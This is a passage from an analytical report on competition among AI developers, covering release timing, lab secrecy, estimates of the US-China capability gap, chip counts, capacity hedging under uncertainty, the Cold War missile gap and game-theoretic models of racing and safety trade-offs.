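The best-documented reaction is OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared it in a memo to staff thirteen days after Google released Gemini 3 on November 18. In the memo, he promised a new reasoning model for the following week that beat Gemini 3 in internal tests (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman called for a "surge" to improve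 ChatGPT and for delays to other work, such as AI agents and advertising. Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. According to 9to5Mac's dates for the earlier models, this was 29 days after GPT-5.1, which came 97 days after GPT-5. OpenAI denied that the release was a response to Google, though it looks like a very fast one. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that OpenAI executives said they were developing several releases at once. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, adds that outside customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished it before the memo.

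Tom Warren's sources gave a different account of the timing, in which OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it forward under pressure from competitors (The Verge, 2025). Warren also writes that OpenAI's planned dates often shift, sometimes because of rivals' announcements or leaks. These accounts are compatible if Google's release affected when OpenAI published a finished model but not how good it was. The shift was also small, at most 20 days, because the original date was also in December.

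A change in release date is weak evidence about the reaction coefficient k, because bringing a release forward narrows the internal-public gap without changing the lab's real capability. Under the memo, OpenAI did move staff and computing resources to ChatGPT, but it took them from other projects, so its total spending did not necessarily rise. The alarm also seems to have been brief. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 did less damage than Altman had feared and that OpenAI hoped to end the code red in January.

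Earlier release dates are more worrying if they shorten safety testing. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* (2025) mentions reports that some employees wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to have more time to improve it. This doesn't establish that OpenAI cut any safety tests, and the company told reporters that it releases models only after following its safety protocols. The Financial Times had stronger evidence in April 2025, when people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months before. They linked this to competitive pressure. More frequent releases would probably have shortened testing somewhat even without a rival, since they leave less time between models.

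Anthropic and OpenAI have also released models on the same day. Epoch AI dates both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex to February 5, 2026, and both companies announced cheaper, more powerful models on September 22 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*). By a rough estimate, if Anthropic's eight releases and OpenAI's six had fallen independently on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays, two or more shared dates would occur about 7% of the time. This suggests that the companies may be timing releases in response to each other, but a conference or a holiday could produce the same clustering.

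The events of late summer could have such a shared cause. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described the frontier as "sort of paused" and compared it to a motor race under a caution flag. The crowded week came two weeks later. Altman told CNBC that updates had sped up partly because everyone had come back from their summer break, which could explain the lull and the burst without oscillation. Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor quoted in the same story, thought the timing was no coincidence. Noah Faro, who leads technology at an AI finance startup, said a lab might learn of a rival's plans by watching how much cloud capacity is available, and that gossip travels fast in the industry.

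OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as the result of years of research, so any coordination of release dates can't have produced the model itself. Faro considered most of the week's other releases upgrades of existing models. Labs can time a launch to within days of a rival's, but a model's capability depends on decisions they made much earlier.

### An experiment on falling behind

Company behavior has many possible causes, so an experiment can help isolate reactions to a rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as competing technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more per round, at 2 or 2.4 units compared with 0.6 or 1 for Safe.

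The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and a separate test of risk attitudes didn't predict their choices. The main results come from a later exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

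The other player's previous move was the strongest predictor. For someone who had played Safe and was level in the race, an Unsafe move by the other player multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.61, p = 0.002). This would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates link a bigger lead to slightly more Unsafe play. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that they take risks when they fall behind.

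Players were also more likely to switch to Safe after their rival had played Safe. This differs from Rattinger's model, in which each side ignores the other's cuts. If labs behaved like these players, a visible slowdown by one might lead another to slow down.

But the players immediately saw every move and the rival's position and accumulated risk, so the experiment had no observation lag and can't show how late information affects choices. They also risked only their own winnings, whereas an unsafe AI system could harm everyone else. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates are only associations, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game. The experiment gives us a modest reason to expect some reaction to rivals, but we can't use it to estimate k for a company.

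### Other reasons for faster releases

Releases could have sped up even if labs reacted little to each other, because AI is doing a growing share of the research that produces the next model. According to Anthropic figures cited by Xinzhiyuan, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude could lead independently rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 12% in May and 26% in August. At OpenAI, AI agents were putting in 3.1 times as many working days as human researchers by mid-August.

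These numbers might explain part of the acceleration in 2026, but they don't explain the earlier acceleration. OpenAI's and Anthropic's release intervals both halved between 2024 and 2025, before Claude could lead even 1% of the work. AI could have been speeding up researchers in smaller ways by then, but probably not enough to double the number of releases.

A change in what labs release fits 2025 better. Segreto notes that developers used to save improvements for an annual flagship, then began publishing smaller updates in between. Training an existing model further is generally cheaper than starting a new one, so a lab can do it more often. Segreto regards the switch to smaller updates as a one-time gain, since a lab can discover only once that it could release improvements in smaller steps. The switch would raise the number of releases without raising the yearly rate of progress, and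 would keep outsiders' information slightly more up to date.

Smaller updates can't fully explain the faster releases, because *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) excludes them and still finds two of five labs accelerating. Rivalry alone doesn't easily explain why only two accelerated, since all five compete in the same market. Segreto similarly found that the time between Google's releases grew in early 2026, although by September Google had released three of its smaller Flash models in six weeks. *Plotting AI model release cadence* lists more funding, better management and a decision to ship more often as alternatives to rivalry, but release dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

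Stock market listings gave OpenAI and Anthropic another motive for frequent releases, since a company preparing to sell shares would want a steady supply of good news, including a model near the top of the rankings. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth more than $1.27 trillion, according to TMTPost's *Large Models Hit "Release Inflation"* (2026), which argues that releases have become a performance target. Listings may have affected the schedule in 2026, but they are a less convincing reason for the halving a year earlier, and a company lists only once.

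Customers are a more lasting influence. In *Teams are moving to new models*, Cawley (2026) reports that, in data from the web-hosting company Vercel, AI models have a half-life of six weeks in use and most traffic goes to models less than two months old. Tunguz estimates that after five months a model keeps between a high single-digit percentage and about 40% of its initial users, compared with roughly 90% for ordinary business software. Some of the users who leave switch to a newer model from the same developer, which would encourage frequent releases even in a monopoly.

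Some customers leave for a rival, so part of customer demand belongs in k rather than in the constant g. Usage data that separated switching to a rival from other switching would help estimate k more than another count of release dates would.

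## How late and how uncertain knowledge of a rival is

AI developers usually learn of a rival's public progress within days and of its private progress after a few months. In the linear equations, lags that short would do little harm, because late observation alone cannot destabilize a race in which restraint exceeds reaction. But the news is often vague, and a planner who fears falling short may respond to the uncertainty by building extra capacity.

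How late a competitor learns about a rival is separate from how far behind the rival is. Suppose a Chinese lab releases a model that matches one an American lab released eight months earlier, and American researchers test it within days. The capability gap is eight months, but the observation lag for the released model is a few days. A rival could also be level or ahead for months without anyone outside knowing.

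### What labs keep in house

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the long first phase of training) about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for at least ten months, from November 2023 to September 2024. Buck gives both figures in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* but thinks keeping models secret this long has become rarer, because competition pushes companies to release them soon after testing.

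Buck, who writes for the AI safety group Redwood Research, also gave a median guess that access to one company's private information is worth about as much as seeing all semi-public AI news 2.5 months early. The private information includes safety methods and company politics as well as model capabilities, and the comparison is with an outsider who already hears a lot of gossip. This is one person's guess, though the company staff Buck asked gave similar answers.

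Staff at a rival lab probably hear at least as much gossip, so 2.5 months seems a reasonable rough estimate of the lag between labs. With the illustrative coefficients used earlier, the lead starts to switch between labs only when the lag exceeds eight months, roughly how long OpenAI kept GPT-4 and o1 to itself. Gossip can also be wrong. Buck has heard that OpenAI assumed other companies already knew how to train models to reason step by step, when they didn't.

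The internal-public gap overstates the observation lag when a company describes a model before releasing it. According to Buck, Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview a month after it began using the model internally, when it had no plans for a general release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) appeared on August 10, so rivals knew about GPT-6 Astra at least 24 days before OpenAI released it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that, two days before the release, OpenAI added that the model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity.

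Some models are never released, so anyone who dates a lab's progress by its releases will miss them. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" in a risk report, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic's report didn't let rivals judge the model's capability precisely. It described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic also admitted that its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability, so a competitor reading the report has little chance of measuring the difference.

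The gap may have widened since then. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources and reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, but it doesn't give the gap in months. Rivals do get glimpses of these models. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But a proof shows what a model can do at its best and is little evidence of how it performs on ordinary research work.

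Buck expected secrecy to return if one company pulled ahead and no longer needed to release its best models to compete. Mills describes secrecy that arises because employees doubt the models are safe to release. Such doubts could lengthen the lag at several companies at once, even if they are closely matched. A lag of the same length also hides more progress when progress is faster.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

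Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the model's learned numbers and anyone can download and run it. Outsiders can start testing almost at once. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, came out 22 days after the Beijing company Z.ai released the model. The first version of *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from CAISI and its British counterpart, came out seven days after the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3. So the US government's lag on a released Chinese model is one to three weeks, plus however long the developer used the model privately before release, which nobody outside knows.

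Estimates of the capability gap differ widely. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026, while tests that DeepSeek chose and reported implied about two months. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March.

CAISI's method treats models like students taking an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

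p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates these scores from the results of many models on many tasks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then checks when American models first matched the Chinese model's score. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

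The choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 90% on a well-known public science test, and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On a software test that CAISI built and kept private, DeepSeek got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. CAISI chose its set of tests before it saw any results, which makes cherry-picking less likely than in a developer's own report. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 tests, with open-weight models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones.

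Similarly, when Artificial Analysis (2026) moved 60% of its index to private test material in October, the best open-weight model's deficit grew from 3 points to 12. It also replaced some of the tests at the same time, so secrecy isn't the only possible cause. The new leader among open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked first among all models on one test of work in a computer terminal but got about half the top score on a scientific version of it.

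| Estimate | Models that trail | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 overall, June 2026 | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity, June 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

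The rows for GLM-5.2 compare its release date with those of the American models CAISI judged similar. CAISI found a smaller gap in cybersecurity than overall. Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite, but they concern a later model and different tests. The four-month average for open-weight models comes from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), which notes that this is slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025.

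A gap in months also depends on the day someone measures it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag from the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first public closed model with an equal score. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4 and 93 days on December 3, because no better open-weight model had come out in between. Using the weights' publication date also makes Moonshot look slightly slower than it was, since Artificial Analysis had already tested the model by October 27.

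The gap may also follow a longer cycle. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it widens whenever a leading lab finds a new method, such as training models to reason, and closes as others work it out. They find that open models have taken half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. If the gap does follow this cycle, its average is a poor guide to the next year, because an unreleased breakthrough could already have widened it again.

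All these estimates compare public models, so the real gap is wider if American labs hold back more than Chinese labs, and narrower if they hold back less. The best guess for the gap between public models in late 2026 is probably three to eight months, which is a wide range for judging whether a rival could overtake within a year.

### Counting chips

Estimates of Chinese chip production differ even more. Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. In September, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the year's total at about 800,000.

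Part of the difference comes from Huawei's existing stock of parts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon from which the chips are built, and that Huawei had obtained them through intermediaries despite US export rules. Huawei's newest chip used two dies, so the stockpile could yield about a million chips if Huawei had enough memory for them. An analyst who looked only at what Chinese factories could make would miss this stockpile.

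Outsiders learned about the stockpile late. Investigators found a TSMC die inside a Huawei chip in October 2024, and an estimate of the stockpile's size came five months later. Outsiders can therefore learn about a rival's hardware much later than about a released model, which anyone can test, because they can't count the chips in a warehouse. Even a perfect count wouldn't show how much capability the chips add, because that also depends on how many are defective, how well they work together and what else China has bought or smuggled in.

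### From uncertainty to excess capacity

Suppose a lab has to choose its capacity before it knows its rival's. Every unit by which it falls short of the rival costs it 4, through lost customers or a lost lead, and every unit by which it overshoots costs 1. These costs are illustrative. Let p be the probability that the rival's level is below the lab's planned capacity. One more unit saves 4 if the rival turns out to be above the plan and wastes 1 if not, so it is worth adding as long as

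4·(1 − p) > 1·p

The two sides are equal at p = 0.8. The best plan therefore matches the 80th percentile of the rival's possible level. The lab will have built too much four times out of five, and it would make the same choice again with the same information. (Inventory planners know this as the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy papers before knowing how many customers will come.)

The next step is to say how the uncertainty grows with the observation lag. Assume that the lab's error about its rival has a standard deviation of 20% after one year and grows with the square root of time, as it does when many small independent surprises add up. For a normal distribution the 80th percentile lies 0.84 standard deviations above the average, so the excess after t years is:

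excess = 0.84 × 20% × √t

This gives an excess of about 12% for a six-month lag, 17% for a year and 24% for two years. The excess is proportional to the square root of the lag, so cutting the lag from two years to six months only halves the excess.

If the lab also has to wait for its capacity, it must forecast across both delays. If a data center takes two years to open and the lab's news is six months old, the lab must forecast two and a half years ahead, and the excess is 27%. Perfect current intelligence would reduce the excess only to 24%. Better intelligence would help more if it revealed the rival's orders, since these largely determine what the rival will have running two years later.

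The rule depends heavily on the ratio between the cost of overbuilding and the cost of falling short. If the two are equal, the best plan is to build to the average estimate, with no excess. If overbuilding costs more, as it might for a company deep in debt, uncertainty makes the lab build less. The rule also assumes that the lab's estimates are right on average, that it wants to match its rival unit for unit, and that it chooses once instead of adjusting as news comes in. It also treats the rival's level as fixed, though the rival may be hedging in the same way.

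When both labs hedge, the excess can be much larger. In Richardson's equations, a lab that reacts to a padded estimate of its rival behaves as if its reaction coefficient k were higher. With the earlier illustrative values (a restraint coefficient of 0.5, a reaction coefficient of 0.4 and a push of 5), the resting level is 50 units. If both labs add 12% to what they think the other has, the effective k rises to about 0.45 and the resting level to about 95.

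Neither lab would see most of that increase as a mistake, because its rival's extra capacity is real. A lab that learned exactly what its rival had would still want 86 units. They would drift back to 50 only if both stopped hedging. In this example, padding reaches 25% at a lag of about 2.2 years, at which point the effective k equals a and the race no longer settles. So a long observation lag can turn a stable race into a runaway if it makes both sides hedge, although the lag alone cannot.

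The result depends heavily on how close k was to a initially. With k at 0.3 and the push at 10, the resting level is also 50, but a six-month lag raises it only to 61 and a two-year lag to 78. Real labs would also learn, and a sensible planner would stop adding 20% a year for uncertainty if a rival's capacity had barely changed for five years.

The estimates of Ascend production imply far more uncertainty than 20%. If a planner treated 200,000 and 800,000 as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the median would be 400,000 chips and the 80th percentile about 630,000, or 58% more. American companies would not necessarily build 58% more compute in response, because they already had far more than China and most of their purchases had little to do with Huawei.

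### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the United States was building up its arsenal while knowing little about the Soviet one. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies had to guess how many missiles would follow. In August 1958 they estimated that the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap" that such forecasts implied.

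Spy satellites began to return film in August 1960. In June 1961 the agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers, though the Air Force argued for more and the Army and Navy for far fewer. By September the agencies had used the photographs to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably four. The forecast of 500 was at least ten times too high. Much of the error came from estimating what Soviet factories could produce, when the Soviet leadership had chosen to make very few of its clumsy first missile and wait for a better one.

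By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 larger Titan IIs on land, and 656 Polaris missiles on 41 submarines. In a speech in San Francisco that year, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, gave an explanation that closely resembles the percentile rule. He said that a strategic planner has to prepare for the worst plausible case and not just the most probable one, and that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans.

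The dates only partly fit this explanation. McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the next month Kennedy asked Congress for ten more Polaris submarines and the capacity to make Minutemen twice as fast. The first Minuteman entered service in October 1962, more than a year after the September estimate. If mistaken counts of existing Soviet missiles had been the main cause, the program should have shrunk once the satellites corrected them.

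In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), Desmond Ball put more weight on domestic politics. Kennedy had promised a stronger defense, the Air Force wanted several times as many Minuteman missiles as it got, and Congress backed the Air Force. In David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), McNamara concedes to Kennedy that 450 missiles would do the job as well as the 950 he was proposing, but says that Congress would not accept fewer than 950.

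A weaker form of McNamara's argument still holds, because satellites in 1961 could count the missiles the Soviet Union already had but not those it would have by 1967. Faster observation does little to reduce uncertainty about what a rival will order in the future. The missile gap is therefore decent evidence that fear of a hidden buildup can start a large program, but poor evidence that better intelligence will then stop it, since people who have come to depend on the program will resist ending it.

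Uncertainty did not always push estimates upward. Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that American forecasts from the early 1960s onward had mostly underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would deploy. The analysts seem to have erred in this direction after badly overestimating earlier.

### DeepSeek's surprise

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says R1 "surprised the world". On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, because investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips.

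Very little of this was secret. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November 2024. In December it released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a technical report that put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. By Cloutier and colleagues' account, V3 had already caught up with GPT-4o. Buck recalls that V3 was much better than most people had expected, including staff at American AI companies. Investors reacted a month later than these experts, to mostly the same information. Better intelligence gathering would not have removed that delay, because it came from inattention.

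R1 was also further from the frontier than it seemed. On Raschka's measure, it trailed the first public model with an equal score by 130 days. OpenAI had an early form of the same approach by November 2023, about 14 months before R1 appeared, though it was presumably weaker. Investors could see a four-month gap between R1 and what OpenAI was selling, but they had no information for comparing R1 with what OpenAI had in its lab.

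The political reaction was as much about slowing China as about building more. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, while members of Congress cited it to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. In April the government began requiring a license to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier rules. Richardson's equations have no term for one side responding to a rival by raising the rival's costs instead of building more itself.

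American compute spending rose, contrary to investors' fears. In early 2025 Alphabet expected to invest $75 billion that year, Amazon about $100 billion and Meta $60 to $65 billion. By October their forecasts were $91 to $93 billion, about $125 billion and $70 to $72 billion. The timing offers little evidence that the companies were responding to DeepSeek. Meta announced its plan three days before Nvidia's fall, and OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion Stargate data-center project on January 21, when few people outside the field had heard of R1. The companies mostly attributed the later increases to customer demand.

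At most, the episode shows that evidence of a cheaper rival didn't make the leaders cut spending. We can't tell from it whether they reacted strongly to China or not at all, since their spending would probably have risen either way.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 caused the same kind of surprise, even though several organizations were by then measuring the gap continuously. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead, and that the release "jolted Silicon Valley". DW, the German broadcaster, listed Kimi K3 as the latest Chinese model to rock financial markets. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts suggested the model could narrow the gap to weeks.

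The government testers published more mixed results seven days after the release. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached between 28 and 29. In a test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. UK AISI and CAISI warned that their overall estimate of the model's cyber ability was unusually uncertain because it came from a single benchmark. The first reactions had some basis, since Kimi K3 was near the top in some kinds of coding, but anyone who ordered compute that week did so before the first government test results were out.

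## Overshoot when rivals plan ahead

Labs in Richardson's equations respond to each other by a fixed rule, but a real lab can work out how its rival will respond before it acts. It may pause if it expects the rival to pause too, or press on if the rival wouldn't notice a pause for a year. When labs reason like this, information about rivals affects how much they build and can also determine whether they have any reason to hold back.

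### When knowing a rival's capability adds danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied a simple case in which teams compete to build the first transformative AI and each decides once how careful to be. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

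The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas with illustrative values.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but labs that constantly test their own models can't return to it, so the practical comparison is between the last two columns. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. If each team knows both capabilities, the leader cuts safety when the other team is close behind. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are closely matched, so secrecy is safer when capability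 varies widely. Openness is safer in the third row, where capability varies less and enmity is low, because a leader can deter the runner-up without giving up much safety.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, a state with score k₁ beats a state with score k₂ with probability

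1/(1 + e^(−m·(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the usual mathematical constant, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95%. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above 6. If luck plays a large part, cutting safety adds little to a team's chance of winning, so even closely matched rivals stay careful. Openness can also add little danger when the better performer always wins, since the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give a risk of about 49% at these values whether capabilities are public or private.

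Decisiveness can rise as a project nears its goal. In an earlier draft, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing key results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough that the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it sharply increased its spending. If AI follows this pattern, openness could become dangerous as projects near their goal, even if it was safe earlier.

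Emery-Xu and colleagues use four historical cases to illustrate how information and the gap between rivals together affect racing. Sputnik publicly revealed a small gap, and the United States sped up. Brazil and Argentina were openly far behind the nuclear powers and did not race. South Africa hid its bomb program and provoked no race. During the missile gap, the United States wrongly believed it was far behind and built more than 1,000 missiles.

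These cases are weak evidence for the model because they mostly concern how fast countries built, while the model is about how much safety they gave up. The size of a gap is also easier to judge afterward. Sputnik alarmed Americans partly because they couldn't tell how far ahead the Soviet Union was. If the model is right, though, the leading American labs are in an awkward position, because their best AI systems score almost the same on public tests.

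### The ceiling when firms see each other stop

In these models everyone chooses once, so nobody learns anything late. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* adds time. Each of two firms gains one unit of capability per unit of time until it stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, depends on the more advanced firm's capability and drops to zero once both have stopped.

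Suppose the firms are level, and one considers going slightly further while the other stands still. The extra capability would raise all its later profits by some percentage but expose them to the hazard in the meantime. If profits would grow at 30% per unit, going further is worthwhile when the hazard is 20%, but not once it reaches 30%. The ceiling is the capability at which the two rates are equal.

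If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past the ceiling. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. Going past the ceiling would be a mistake even if the rival had stopped, and it would be even less profitable if the rival kept advancing.

The ceiling can be well beyond where a firm would stop without competition. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with capability. With illustrative values, their formulas put the ceiling at about 3.5 units of capability, while a firm whose rival never left the starting point would stop at about 1.9. If the firms always split the market equally, both numbers fall to 1.0. (The prize grows at a rate of 0.3 per unit of capability, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4.) Stopping overshoot counts only the distance beyond the ceiling, so a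 race with no stopping overshoot can still go much further than one firm would alone.

### When news of a stop is slow

Fudenberg and Koh then let news of a stop arrive at rate ω, after a random delay that averages 1/ω. A firm that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't reached it yet.

During the delay, the firm that stops first has its capability frozen while its rival keeps improving, and the rival's progress still risks disaster. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is worse for the firm than racing forever. Endless racing is then an equilibrium, and disaster is certain to happen eventually. Equilibria in which both firms stop also exist, so a long delay does not make endless racing inevitable.

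Their main example has a constant hazard λ of 1 per unit of time. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β of 0.25, and firms discount future profits at a rate r of 0.1. Relative to current profits, stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever is worth 1.2. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if ω is below

r·α/(λ − α + β) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15

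so the average delay must be longer than 15 units. If a unit is a year, that means 15 years, in a race that would on average end in disaster after one. Lowering the hazard to 0.55, barely enough for the firms to want to stop, shortens the required delay to six years. A delay of several months could not sustain endless racing in either case, provided each firm is certain that the other is rational.

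When news travels quickly, the firms stop in finite time but may still overshoot. Each would prefer the other to stop first, since it could then gain a little more capability before the news reached it. That lead is worth little, and every extra day of joint racing leaves both firms worse off, so neither delays stopping for long.

The result requires two limits on what happens beyond the ceiling. The rate at which a rival's progress erodes a firm's profits must never fall below some positive number h, and the hazard plus this erosion must never exceed some number H. If ω is above a cutoff ω₀, the expected overshoot is at most

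1/ω + 2.72·H/[h·(ω − ω₀)], where ω₀ = 2.72·H·(r + H)/h

In the example, h is 0.25 and H is 1.25, which makes ω₀ about 18. If a unit is again a year, the guarantee applies only when the average delay is under 20 days. The expected overshoot is then at most about five months of progress for an average delay of a week, and about 15 days of progress for an average delay of a day. The actual overshoot could be much smaller. The formula is useful for showing that the overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay once news is very fast, but it is little help with delays of several months.

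### Why faster news can backfire

So far each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival will never stop. Two rational firms then have two ways to end the race, which faster news affects in opposite directions.

The two firms can agree to stop on a set date, but each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other stopped. A firm loses little by waiting for proof when news is fast, so faster news makes this plan harder to sustain. Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news helps here, because a rational rival will follow sooner.

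Suppose each firm in the main example thinks there is about an 8.3% chance (odds of 9 to 100) that its rival is rational. Stopping on an agreed date is an equilibrium when the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units. Between 2.3 and 0.56 units, waiting for proof is too tempting and stopping first is too risky, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.56 units, stopping first is worthwhile, and the worst outcome becomes less likely. A monitoring program would therefore make things worse if it cut the delay from three units to one, but would help if it cut the delay to half a unit.

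In this example, the problem arises only when each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news helps, and below about 5%, the firms race forever however fast news travels. These percentages are so low because the hazard is extreme, which makes even a small chance of stopping together valuable. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the problem arises between about 34% and 42%, and two governments could plausibly trust each other about that much.

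### Pacing when progress is hidden

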